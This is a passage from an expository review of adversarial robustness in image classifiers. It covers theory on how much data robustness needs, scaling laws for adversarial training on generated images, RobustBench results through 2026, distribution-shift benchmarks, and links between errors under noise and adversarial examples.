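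Suppose there are $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 5. Any one entry of an input is then nearly useless for telling the classes apart, because the noise is five times as large as the signal. But a single labelled example is enough to build an accurate linear classifier, with weights $w = yx$. For a new input $x'$ with label $y'$, the score $y'\,w \cdot x'$ averages $d$, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, because the signal adds up over all the dimensions while the noise mostly cancels. Fewer than one new input in 10,000 therefore gets the wrong label.

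As with any linear score, an attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ can lower this one by $\epsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For him the noise in the weights doesn't cancel, because every weight helps him, including those that consist mostly of noise. A typical weight has a size of about $0.8\sigma$, which gives

$$\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 \approx 0.8\,\epsilon\,\sigma\, d .$$

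If $\sigma$ grows as $d^{1/4}$, the attacker's pull grows as $d^{5/4}$, faster than the signal, which grows as $d$. In the example, a budget of 0.25 produces a pull of slightly more than 10,000, which cancels the signal, so about half of the new inputs get the wrong label.

More examples help because averaging shrinks the noise in the weights. With $w$ set to the average of $y_i x_i$ over $n$ examples, the noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ and the signal stays the same. The part of the pull that comes from noise drops below the signal when

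$$n > 0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2 ,$$

and since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, the number of examples needed is of the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. In 10,000 dimensions, four examples cut the pull to about 5,400 and remove nearly all the errors. The difference becomes serious in larger spaces. In 100 million dimensions with $\sigma = 50$, one example would still be enough for unaltered inputs, but a learner would need about 100 just to bring the attacker's pull down to the size of the signal.

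Schmidt and colleagues prove this up to constant factors. For perturbation budgets $\epsilon$ up to 1/4, averaging gives a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, once the number of training examples $n$ reaches a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. For budgets below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, a single example is enough even under attack.

### Why a cleverer algorithm doesn't help

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can need much less data than averaging does. If $n$ is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, which a classifier would get by giving every input the same label. This holds even for nonlinear classifiers and unlimited computing power.

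The proof treats $\theta$ as random and derives what a learner can infer about it from $n$ examples. The best estimate is a shrunken average, $\bar z$, whose entries have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, which is small when $n$ is far below $\sigma^2$. Given only those examples, new positive and negative inputs follow Gaussian distributions of the same shape, centred on $\bar z$ and $-\bar z$ respectively. If every entry of $\bar z$ is smaller than $\epsilon$ in magnitude, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from each positive input and add it to each negative one. Both distributions are then identical and centred on zero, so no rule based on the examples can separate them. The factor of $\log d$ arises because even the largest of the $d$ entries must be smaller than $\epsilon$.

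This attack uses one fixed change per class, and the same change works against every classifier trained on those examples, so transfer can occur even in a simple setting without a deep network. But the model predicts much less transfer between classifiers that share no training examples. In the 10,000-dimensional example, an attack designed for weights learned from one example has only about 4% of its effect on weights learned from another, because it mostly exploits the noise in the first example. Szegedy's team found that adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half of MNIST fooled a network trained on the other half far more often than random noise did. A shortage of examples can explain why networks with the same training data share errors, but it leaves much of the transfer between separate datasets unexplained.

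### Data that need fewer examples

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every number in an input is either +1 or −1, and each matches the pattern of its class with a probability slightly above one half. One example is again enough to classify unaltered inputs, and linear classifiers again need on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples to resist small attacks. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example. Rounding is a real defence here because every unaltered input already has rounded values, whereas in the earlier two-input classifier it only hid a weakness from the gradient.

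Most pixels in MNIST images are almost fully black or white. Researchers replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds and found that it needed far fewer training digits to become robust. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the thresholds gave nearly the best robustness then known without any change to the training algorithm. The network could in principle have learned such thresholds, so building them in made up for missing data. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are spread over the whole range, thresholds made no significant difference.

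The team also varied the number of real pictures. They trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. For each subset they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes, so that a poor choice of settings wouldn't look like a lack of data. On all three collections, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more pictures than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. Only SVHN was large enough for accuracy to level off, and clean accuracy did so with significantly fewer pictures than robust accuracy.

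They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly. The experiments on subsets support this only indirectly, because they can't go beyond CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Other researchers have since added pictures to test the idea.

### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Labelling pictures is expensive, but the Gaussian problem suggests that most of the extra pictures used to make a classifier robust don't need human labels. A classifier built from one labelled example already gets more than 99% of unaltered inputs right. It can then label any number of further inputs, and averaging those gives weights that resist attack. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues applied this idea to CIFAR-10 by adding unlabelled pictures to the training set. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, gives their network a robust accuracy of 59.53% at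 the usual budget of 8/255. A year earlier, the best published figure was 47%, which Schmidt's team had measured with a weaker attack. The two networks also differed in design and training, so the extra data doesn't explain all of the gain of more than 12 points.

Suitable unlabelled pictures eventually run out, so researchers turned to generating them. Rebuffi and colleagues were among the first, in 2021. Later work relies on diffusion models, networks that start from random static and remove noise step by step until a new picture appears. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, these artificial collections had grown to as many as 50 million pictures by 2023. That year, Wang, Pang and colleagues used better diffusion models to reach 70.69% (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*). Another group then raised this to 71.07% by changing the classifier's architecture.

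A generator for CIFAR-10 learns from the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier, so it has no further information about what cats and ships look like. It does add an assumption about how to fill the space between known pictures, and it supplies extra training examples there. If that is enough to raise robust accuracy by many points, the original pictures already contained much of the necessary information, and adversarial training had not extracted it. In that case, "too little data" describes what a particular training method needs, rather than a limit like the one in the theorem, which holds for every method.

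### A formula for the effect of more data

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with the number of training pictures, their quality and the size of the network. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures. They showed each network nearly every picture only once, so a larger dataset meant more different pictures. They did 238 training runs in total.

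To vary the quality, they used three diffusion-type generators and let one of them take fewer noise-removing steps, which gives worse pictures. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This passes real and generated pictures through a fixed, already trained network and compares the outputs of one of its inner layers. If the outputs have means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

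$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

The value is 0 when the means and covariances match exactly. The seven quality levels ranged from 35.54, for the generator with five steps, down to 1.65.

The team then fitted a formula of the kind that other researchers use to predict how language models improve with size. With $N$ for the number of weights and $D$ for the number of pictures, the fitted version is

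$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

$L$ is a loss on the test pictures that combines errors on clean pictures with the change in the network's output under attack. It has three terms. The first shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and the third is a floor that remains however large both become. Worse training pictures raise the floor and also make the second term smaller, so adding more of them helps less.

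A straight line fitted to the team's runs turns the loss into an accuracy, $1.2575 - 0.7496L$. This is accuracy under 40-step PGD, so it runs about a point above the AutoAttack figure. Putting numbers into the two formulas gives these predictions:

| Weights | Pictures | FID | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 5 million | 1.65 | 0.84 | 63% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.73 | 71% |
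| 316 million | 1 billion | 1.65 | 0.69 | 74% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

Increasing the number of training images from 5 million to 100 million raises accuracy by about eight points, but another tenfold increase adds only about three. Even with unlimited images from the best generator, accuracy would reach only about 84%. Reaching the plateau, six points higher, would require generated images that match real ones perfectly.

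The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more pictures. Earlier teams had used networks too large for their datasets. The 2023 network of Wang, Pang and colleagues had 267 million weights. With the same amount of computing, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more pictures and reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network trained entirely on generated pictures reached 71.7%, so real pictures were not essential in the final training set.

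Their best network had 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million generated samples drawn from 300 million different pictures, with one real CIFAR-10 picture mixed in for every seven generated ones. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, three points above the previous best, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%. Network size, data and computing all increased together, so we can't attribute the gain to the pictures alone.

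### How far to trust the plateau

From the fitted curve, the team estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect pictures, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They conclude that progress will have to come from better training algorithms and architectures, since scaling up current methods would take too much computation.

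Good evidence supports the formula within the range the team tested. It predicted the losses of networks trained on data of two quality levels that the team had left out when fitting it. The team also used it to choose the sizes of new networks, which did better than earlier ones with the same amount of computation. It is therefore fairly safe to predict that doubling the dataset adds roughly one point for this kind of network.

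The plateau is much less certain. The team's largest run used somewhat more than $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate for human performance extends the curve by nearly nine orders of magnitude. The formula also has a floor built in. For $10^{25}$ operations with pictures of FID 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.61, which the team converts to an accuracy of about 80%. The team also tried a plain power law with no floor, which predicts 0.50 (about 88%), and a version that allows for overfitting to poor pictures, which predicts 0.63 (about 79%). All three fit the existing runs reasonably well, and only much larger runs could show which is right.

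The conversion from loss to accuracy adds another uncertainty, because its straight line would put accuracy above 100% for any loss below about 0.34. The true relation must therefore bend somewhere, and the plateau lies beyond the range of losses used to fit the line. The third version of the formula has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau from 90% to 87%. All the networks also belonged to one family of architectures and were trained with one method on one small dataset. A different method could have a different floor, just as the threshold layer changed the amount of data needed on MNIST.

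### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for an independent reason why robust accuracy should stop short of 100%. Perhaps some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. Nearly all changes within 8/255 look harmless, but an attack on a robust network searches for the exceptions. If the network relies on the same parts of a picture as people do, changing those parts may mislead people too.

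Three members of the team classified the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They classified the attacked versions first, rating their confidence as high or low, and then the originals. On average they got about 64% of the attacked pictures right, and each of them did at least 21% worse than on the originals. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked pictures right.

If people correctly labeled all 7,371 pictures that the classifier still got right after the attack, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would average 90.46%. This is very close to the 90% plateau, and the team takes the agreement as support for both figures.

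An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four judges (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, which is 28% of the network's failures and 7.3% of the full test set. The latter figure is below the human error of nearly 10%. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. These pictures had come to resemble another class, such as a horse that now looked like a dog. The others had become too ambiguous to show any clear object.

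An invalid picture isn't an adversarial example under the usual definition, because its correct label has changed, but a benchmark that keeps the old label still counts the network's answer as an error. When the team removed the 727 invalid pictures, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. Invalid pictures therefore account for some of the network's 2,629 apparent failures, but in the other 1,900 or so, the network misclassified pictures that people could still recognise.

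The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The people also misread more than a tenth of the originals in this set, so about three points of their estimated error would have occurred without any attack. The pictures were designed to fool this network, and attacks on a different one would have produced different pictures and perhaps a different human score. No one designed an attack against the three people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robust accuracy. All three were researchers on the project. A larger study with outside participants would give a better estimate, though it would probably still find some invalid pictures.

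The same problem may affect training. The team describes one case in which the ten-step attack used during training turned a horse into something people could take for either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training still requires the network to call it a horse. If this happens often, some of the extra examples in adversarial training carry the wrong label, and adding more pictures won't correct that. The team suggests removing such pictures from training as well as from the benchmark, but didn't test whether this would help.

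### The top of the leaderboard in 2026

The 74% dates from 2024, and progress since then has been small. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. The highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.28%, and the newest network listed dated from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, another 2026 paper, still ranks the Bartoldson team's network first. A better network may exist that nobody has submitted to RobustBench.

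The leading network gained the additional 1.6 points without more pictures. It uses a technique that *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) introduced for already trained networks. The technique compares each value inside the network with that value's average over the training set and blocks small deviations before they reach the next nonlinear unit, so an attacker can no longer use many small deviations that add up. The network has the same architecture as the Bartoldson team's best network and nearly the same clean accuracy, so it is probably that network with this step added.

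| CIFAR-10 network | Main change | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | Unlabelled pictures | 59.53% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | Better generated pictures | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated pictures, larger network | 73.71% |
| *MeanSparse*, 2024 | Step added after training | 75.28% |

The leading ImageNet network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 62.12%. This isn't directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 figure, since the perturbation budget is only 4/255 and there are 1,000 classes. Bunzel reports that 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks on the leaderboard use no extra training data, so progress on ImageNet has mostly come from other changes.

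The leading network applies the *MeanSparse* step to a Swin-L, a large transformer. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that the Swin-L's developers trained it by going through ImageNet 300 times, varying the pictures heavily on each pass and attacking each one with three steps of PGD. ImageNet has 1.2 million photographs, so the network trained on about 360 million attacked pictures. That is comparable to the 500 million samples in the largest CIFAR-10 run, although the ImageNet pictures are variations on far fewer originals.

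Reznik and colleagues also give results for a smaller transformer with the same training schedule and budget. It reached 49.7% on a sample of 1,000 test pictures, compared with 62.3% for the Swin-L. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference is too large to be sampling error. The Swin-L has more than twice as many weights and a different design, and either could explain the difference. At least on ImageNet, researchers have gained many points of robust accuracy without collecting more photographs.

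Robust networks are also still less accurate on ordinary pictures. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network is 93.6% accurate on them, while Bunzel gives 99.5% for the best ordinary network. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. Some of this difference comes from architecture and extra data, but when Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the average gap was still 8.5 points. The Gaussian problem has no such loss of accuracy, since with enough examples the same weights do well with and without an attacker. Either real networks still have far too little data, or something else makes robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict.

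The leaderboard results all come from networks with adversarial training, and larger training sets may do less for networks trained without it. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 ready-made networks under black-box attacks. Ten times as much training data was associated with a fall of only about three percentage points in the attacks' success rate, even though the attacks made visible changes, such as adding noise and masks, and did not use gradients.

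## Comparisons of existing models trained on different data

Zimmerli and colleagues tested networks that others had already trained. Companies and laboratories have published networks trained on billions of pictures, and comparing them lets researchers study training data on a scale that few could afford to reproduce. But two published networks usually differ in size, design and training method as well as in data.

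Most of these tests also involve no attacker searching for the change that a particular network handles worst. They give every network the same pictures from outside the training distribution, such as foggy photographs or paintings.

### Damaged photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage. Three are types of noise, four are types of blur, four imitate weather or changes in daylight, and four are digital faults such as heavy compression. Each kind comes in five strengths. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these 15 kinds of damage but allow training on other distortions.

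The score for damage type $c$ compares a network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ at the five strengths $s$ with those of AlexNet, the 2012 network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} .$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest types of damage from dominating the average over all 15. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7%. Its error rate on undamaged pictures was 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, so errors had fallen by 45% on undamaged pictures but by only 23% on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured robustness separately from accuracy by counting only the errors that the damage added, and the ResNets did slightly worse than AlexNet.

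Even the file format can affect the results. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested a network on pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly, but only 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which also have light JPEG compression that people can hardly see.

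### Paintings, new photographs and selected failures

ImageNet's creators told their annotators to collect only photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr. Crowd workers and then graduate students removed pictures with wrong labels. ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

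When models were tested on renditions, the kind of pictures in the training set mattered more than their number. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many labelled pictures, lowered the error only to 62.8%. Distorting the original training pictures in varied ways lowered it to 53.2%. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures could also help, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains renditions.

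The team found no method that helped with every kind of shift. For example, they trained networks to recognise types of business from street photographs of North American shopfronts. Error rates roughly doubled on shopfronts in France, and none of the distortion methods helped much.

ImageNet-A contains photographs that a network gets wrong. They are unaltered, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built the set by downloading pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and removing those for which a ResNet-50 gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that the set has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes and that mainstream networks do worse on it than on the other robustness test sets. The selection makes these scores hard to interpret, because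 a ResNet-50 is bound to do badly on its own failures, and a different network can do better simply because it makes different mistakes.

A gentler test is to collect the same kind of data again. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, made by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet set, called ImageNetV2, and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 set. The newest networks lost the least accuracy. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had gradually tuned their networks to the old test pictures, because such tuning should have made the newest networks lose the most.

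Part of the drop may come from the way the new set was made. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that corrected for statistical biases in the collection of ImageNetV2 and estimated a drop of only 3.6 points. However, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that people do about equally well on both sets.

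### Rotations and shifts

Slightly rotating a photograph changes almost every pixel value, often by far more than 8/255, so the usual perturbation budgets don't cover it, even though people barely notice the change. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that small rotations and shifts alone significantly lower accuracy.

An attacker searching for the worst way to rotate and shift a picture has only three numbers to choose, an angle and two distances. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, describes three ways to search: following the gradient, trying every combination on a grid, or keeping the worst of several random choices. The last two need no access to the network's weights. Accuracy fell by 34% to 90%, depending on the network and dataset, even though the training had included similarly altered pictures. A network can therefore handle most rotations of a picture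 and still fail on one that an attacker easily finds.

### Why CLIP handles new kinds of pictures better

Around 2021, a new kind of model did much better on several of these test sets. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It has one network for pictures and one for text, and a contrastive loss trains them to give similar outputs when a picture and a caption belong together and different outputs when they don't. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest.

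More accurate networks usually do better on shifted test sets too, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. Fang and colleagues use a measure called effective robustness. They fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet networks on the shifted set from their accuracy on ImageNet. For a new model $f$,

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

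Suppose ordinary networks with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model that also scores 75% on ImageNet but 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points (69 minus 63). Fang and colleagues report roughly these drops from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, 12 points for ordinary networks and 6 for CLIP models.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and the team tested five possible causes of its robustness:

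- **The number of training pictures.** Earlier studies had trained networks on random subsets of a dataset. Accuracy fell with fewer pictures, but effective robustness stayed the same.
- **Captions during training.** The team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one network on pictures and captions and another on the same pictures with class labels. Neither was more robust than the other, and neither came close to CLIP.
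- **The phrases used for classification.** In more than a hundred experiments with different wordings, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and by no more than if the team had mixed in random guesses.
- **The contrastive loss.** Networks trained on ImageNet pictures with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.
- **The source of the pictures.** This was the only change that made a large difference.

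The evidence for the last point comes from about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. A CLIP model that another group had trained on them reached 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted sets. Fang and colleagues trained a second model on the same pictures, first without any text, and then with class labels for the 11% of pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. Captions had mainly let researchers use a wider range of pictures, because nobody had to sort them into classes first.

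Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to a more diverse training set, but they didn't vary diversity on its own. They compared ImageNet with the Flickr collection, which differs from it in many ways. Some of the gain may also come from training pictures that resemble the test pictures. A network trained on unsorted web pictures has probably seen many renditions, such as drawings and toys, which ImageNet excluded on purpose, so ImageNet-R is less of a shift for that network. The Flickr models were also much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, so the team had to assume that the same cause operates at CLIP's scale.

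### Thirty-six models and six kinds of change

The study by Zimmerli and colleagues covers newer models and a much wider range of data, from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. It applies six kinds of change:

- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- semi-transparent circles over the picture, like those in some online tests for telling people from bots;
- semi-transparent grids of coloured polygons;
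- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on black or randomly patterned backgrounds;
- the damage from ImageNet-C;
- the renditions from ImageNet-R.

For the last two kinds, the team estimated the attack success rate from the fall in accuracy. When they checked this method on the other attacks, it gave values about three points too low.

The average success rate over the six kinds fell by 3.16 points for every tenfold increase in training pictures. But larger networks usually train on larger datasets, and the two sizes had a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. When the team fitted both together, they got

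$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{pictures}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights}).$$

Going from the smallest dataset to the largest lowers the success rate by about 13 points by the first estimate, but only about 2 by the second. Most of the apparent benefit of more data therefore comes from network size. The DINOv2 models support the estimate for size. All four were trained on the same 142 million pictures, but the average success rate was about 33% for the smallest (23 million weights) and 10.3% for the largest (1.14 billion).

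The figure of 0.46 probably understates the effect of more data on a given network, though. Two CLIP models of the same size, trained on pictures chosen by the same method, had average attack success rates of 27.1% with 400 million pictures and 24.3% with 2.5 billion. For two versions of another model, BEiTv2, adding a larger version of ImageNet to the original training set cut the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%. These differences amount to roughly 3.5 and 5 points per tenfold increase in data.

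The quality of the largest datasets may partly explain the discrepancy. The team split the models into those trained on pictures collected in bulk from the web and the rest. In each group, the success rate fell by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in dataset size, but at the same size it was nearly seven points higher for the models trained on web pictures. Since the largest datasets come from the web, fitting one line to all the models makes extra data look less useful. None of these fits comes with error bars, and because the 36 models come from a few families, they amount to far fewer than 36 independent tests.

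Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of training pictures can matter more than quantity. Attacks succeeded least often against DINOv2's largest model, although some of its competitors had trained on about 155 times as many pictures. DINOv2 also used a different training method from those competitors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. However, training method made little difference on average. Attacks succeeded 28% of the time against both contrastively trained models and models trained without labels, and 34% of the time against models trained in the ordinary way with labels.

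The averages also hide large differences between kinds of change. The following accuracies come from multiplying each model's accuracy on unaltered pictures by the share of labels that survived the change:

| Model | Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Attack success, most opaque circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 80.0% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 99.6% |
| Swin V2-L | 14 million | 87.2% | 72.9% | 68.5% | 12.2% |
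| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 86.7% | 78.4% | 79.9% | 26.6% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 5 billion | 81.3% | 64.8% | 89.6% | 86.8% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400 (2025) | 22 billion | 74.1% | 61.7% | 86.4% | 65.9% |

In the original 2020 test, ResNet-50 labelled 36.1% of the renditions correctly. The CLIP model and SigLIP 2, a similar model from Google, now label more than 85% correctly. Of the labels that SigLIP 2 gets right on photographs, 4.0% turn into errors on renditions, the lowest share of any model in the study. But the circles fool both models on most pictures. Swin V2-L is far more robust to them, although it was trained on a tiny fraction of the data.

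This pattern makes sense if broad training data help mainly with the variations they contain. The web has many drawings and pictures of toys but few photographs covered with translucent circles. Filtering can also remove useful variation. The two models in the earlier comparison were trained on pictures selected by their metadata. A CLIP model trained on two billion pictures filtered for quality resisted colour changes better than those two, but the most opaque circles fooled it more often. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had discarded pictures of partly hidden objects.

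### Training on masks, and six people

The team then tested whether a network can learn to classify masked pictures. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for three more rounds on ImageNet, with half of the pictures covered by polygon grids. They made three versions, each with a different mixture of masks.

The networks' resistance to attack carried over to shapes they had never seen. On grids of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons, attack success was below 16% for all three versions, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original network. The resistance also carried over to different numbers of polygons, rotated grids and stronger masks, but less well to new colours. The version trained with one colour scheme did clearly worse on the other two, and all three did worse on a scheme that none had seen, although the two trained with more colours lost less. Clean accuracy was between 75% and 77%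 for the three versions, compared with 80% for the original.

For comparison, six people labelled masked pictures from ten easily distinguished classes, with 25 pictures at each strength:

| | No mask | Faint | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Original ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on masks | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
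| DINOv2-B | 100% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

Zimmerli and colleagues write that people did better at every strength, but their numbers support this only for the strongest masks. Three of the five networks they tested beat the people on faint masks, and the one trained on masks also did so on medium ones. The human figure at each strength is based on 150 answers, so a difference of one or two points means little. The six-point gap at the strongest setting is more convincing. A small amount of targeted training also moved the network a long way, from 26% to 87%.

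### How errors under noise relate to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argue that a classifier's failures on damaged pictures are closely related to its failures under adversarial attack, at least when the damage is random noise.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat near a picture. If the attacker adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies get a wrong label, the L2 distance from the picture to the nearest error is

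$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noisy copies are much further away, because noise in 3,072 values has a total length of about $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. A rare error under noise thus implies an adversarial change about 24 times smaller than the noise. This also fits the finding of Sutton and colleagues that random changes only twice as long as a successful attack almost never cause errors.

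Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most pictures lay close to the predicted line. So adversarial examples are no closer than we should expect from the errors under noise, and we don't need strange "pockets" to explain them.

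A related theorem holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If the classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within the distance $d$ of an input it mislabels. The theorem bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies, not from the original picture.

The formula also shows why good results under noise offer so little protection. A network with a flat boundary can misclassify at most about one in 3.5 million noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ if its nearest error is to be at least 0.5 away, a common L2 budget. If it misclassifies one in a thousand, the nearest error is only 0.31 away, and an ordinary test set could not distinguish between these two error rates.

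If errors under noise and vulnerability to attack are related, training against one should reduce the other. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more accurate under noise and that training with noise made them somewhat more robust to attack, though each method helped most with the failure it targeted. Several defences that relied on gradient masking brought no improvement under noise, so a simple noise test could have exposed their weakness earlier.

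The connection has exceptions. Both methods made networks less accurate on images with reduced contrast or fog, and Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on fog. On the most severe contrast changes, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks but did no better under noise, because its decision boundary wasn't close to flat. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) also cites evidence that networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack.

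Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested whether enough ordinary data eliminates both test errors and adversarial errors. They used an artificial picture-classification problem for which they could approximate an unlimited training set. The remaining test errors lay near the true boundary between the classes, on pictures that people also find difficult. But adversarial examples still existed almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only pictures that the problem might produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. So even nearly unlimited data from the training distribution left the network fragile just outside that distribution, and adding noisy copies covered part of this outside region.

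### Robustness to common changes under attack

Zimmerli and colleagues tested six kinds of change, none of which used gradients, and they list gradient attacks as future work. The 10.3% success rate they report for DINOv2-G therefore doesn't show how that model would do against PGD. A model can score high on these tests and still fail completely under attack, as can a model with 95% clean accuracy.

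Attackers had already bypassed Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method proposed as a defence, when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it, but it still made a network much more stable under small ordinary changes, such as a slight tilt or a gradual change in brightness. On ImageNet-R, however, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 mislabelled 68.6% of the renditions, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary network, partly because it was less accurate on all pictures.

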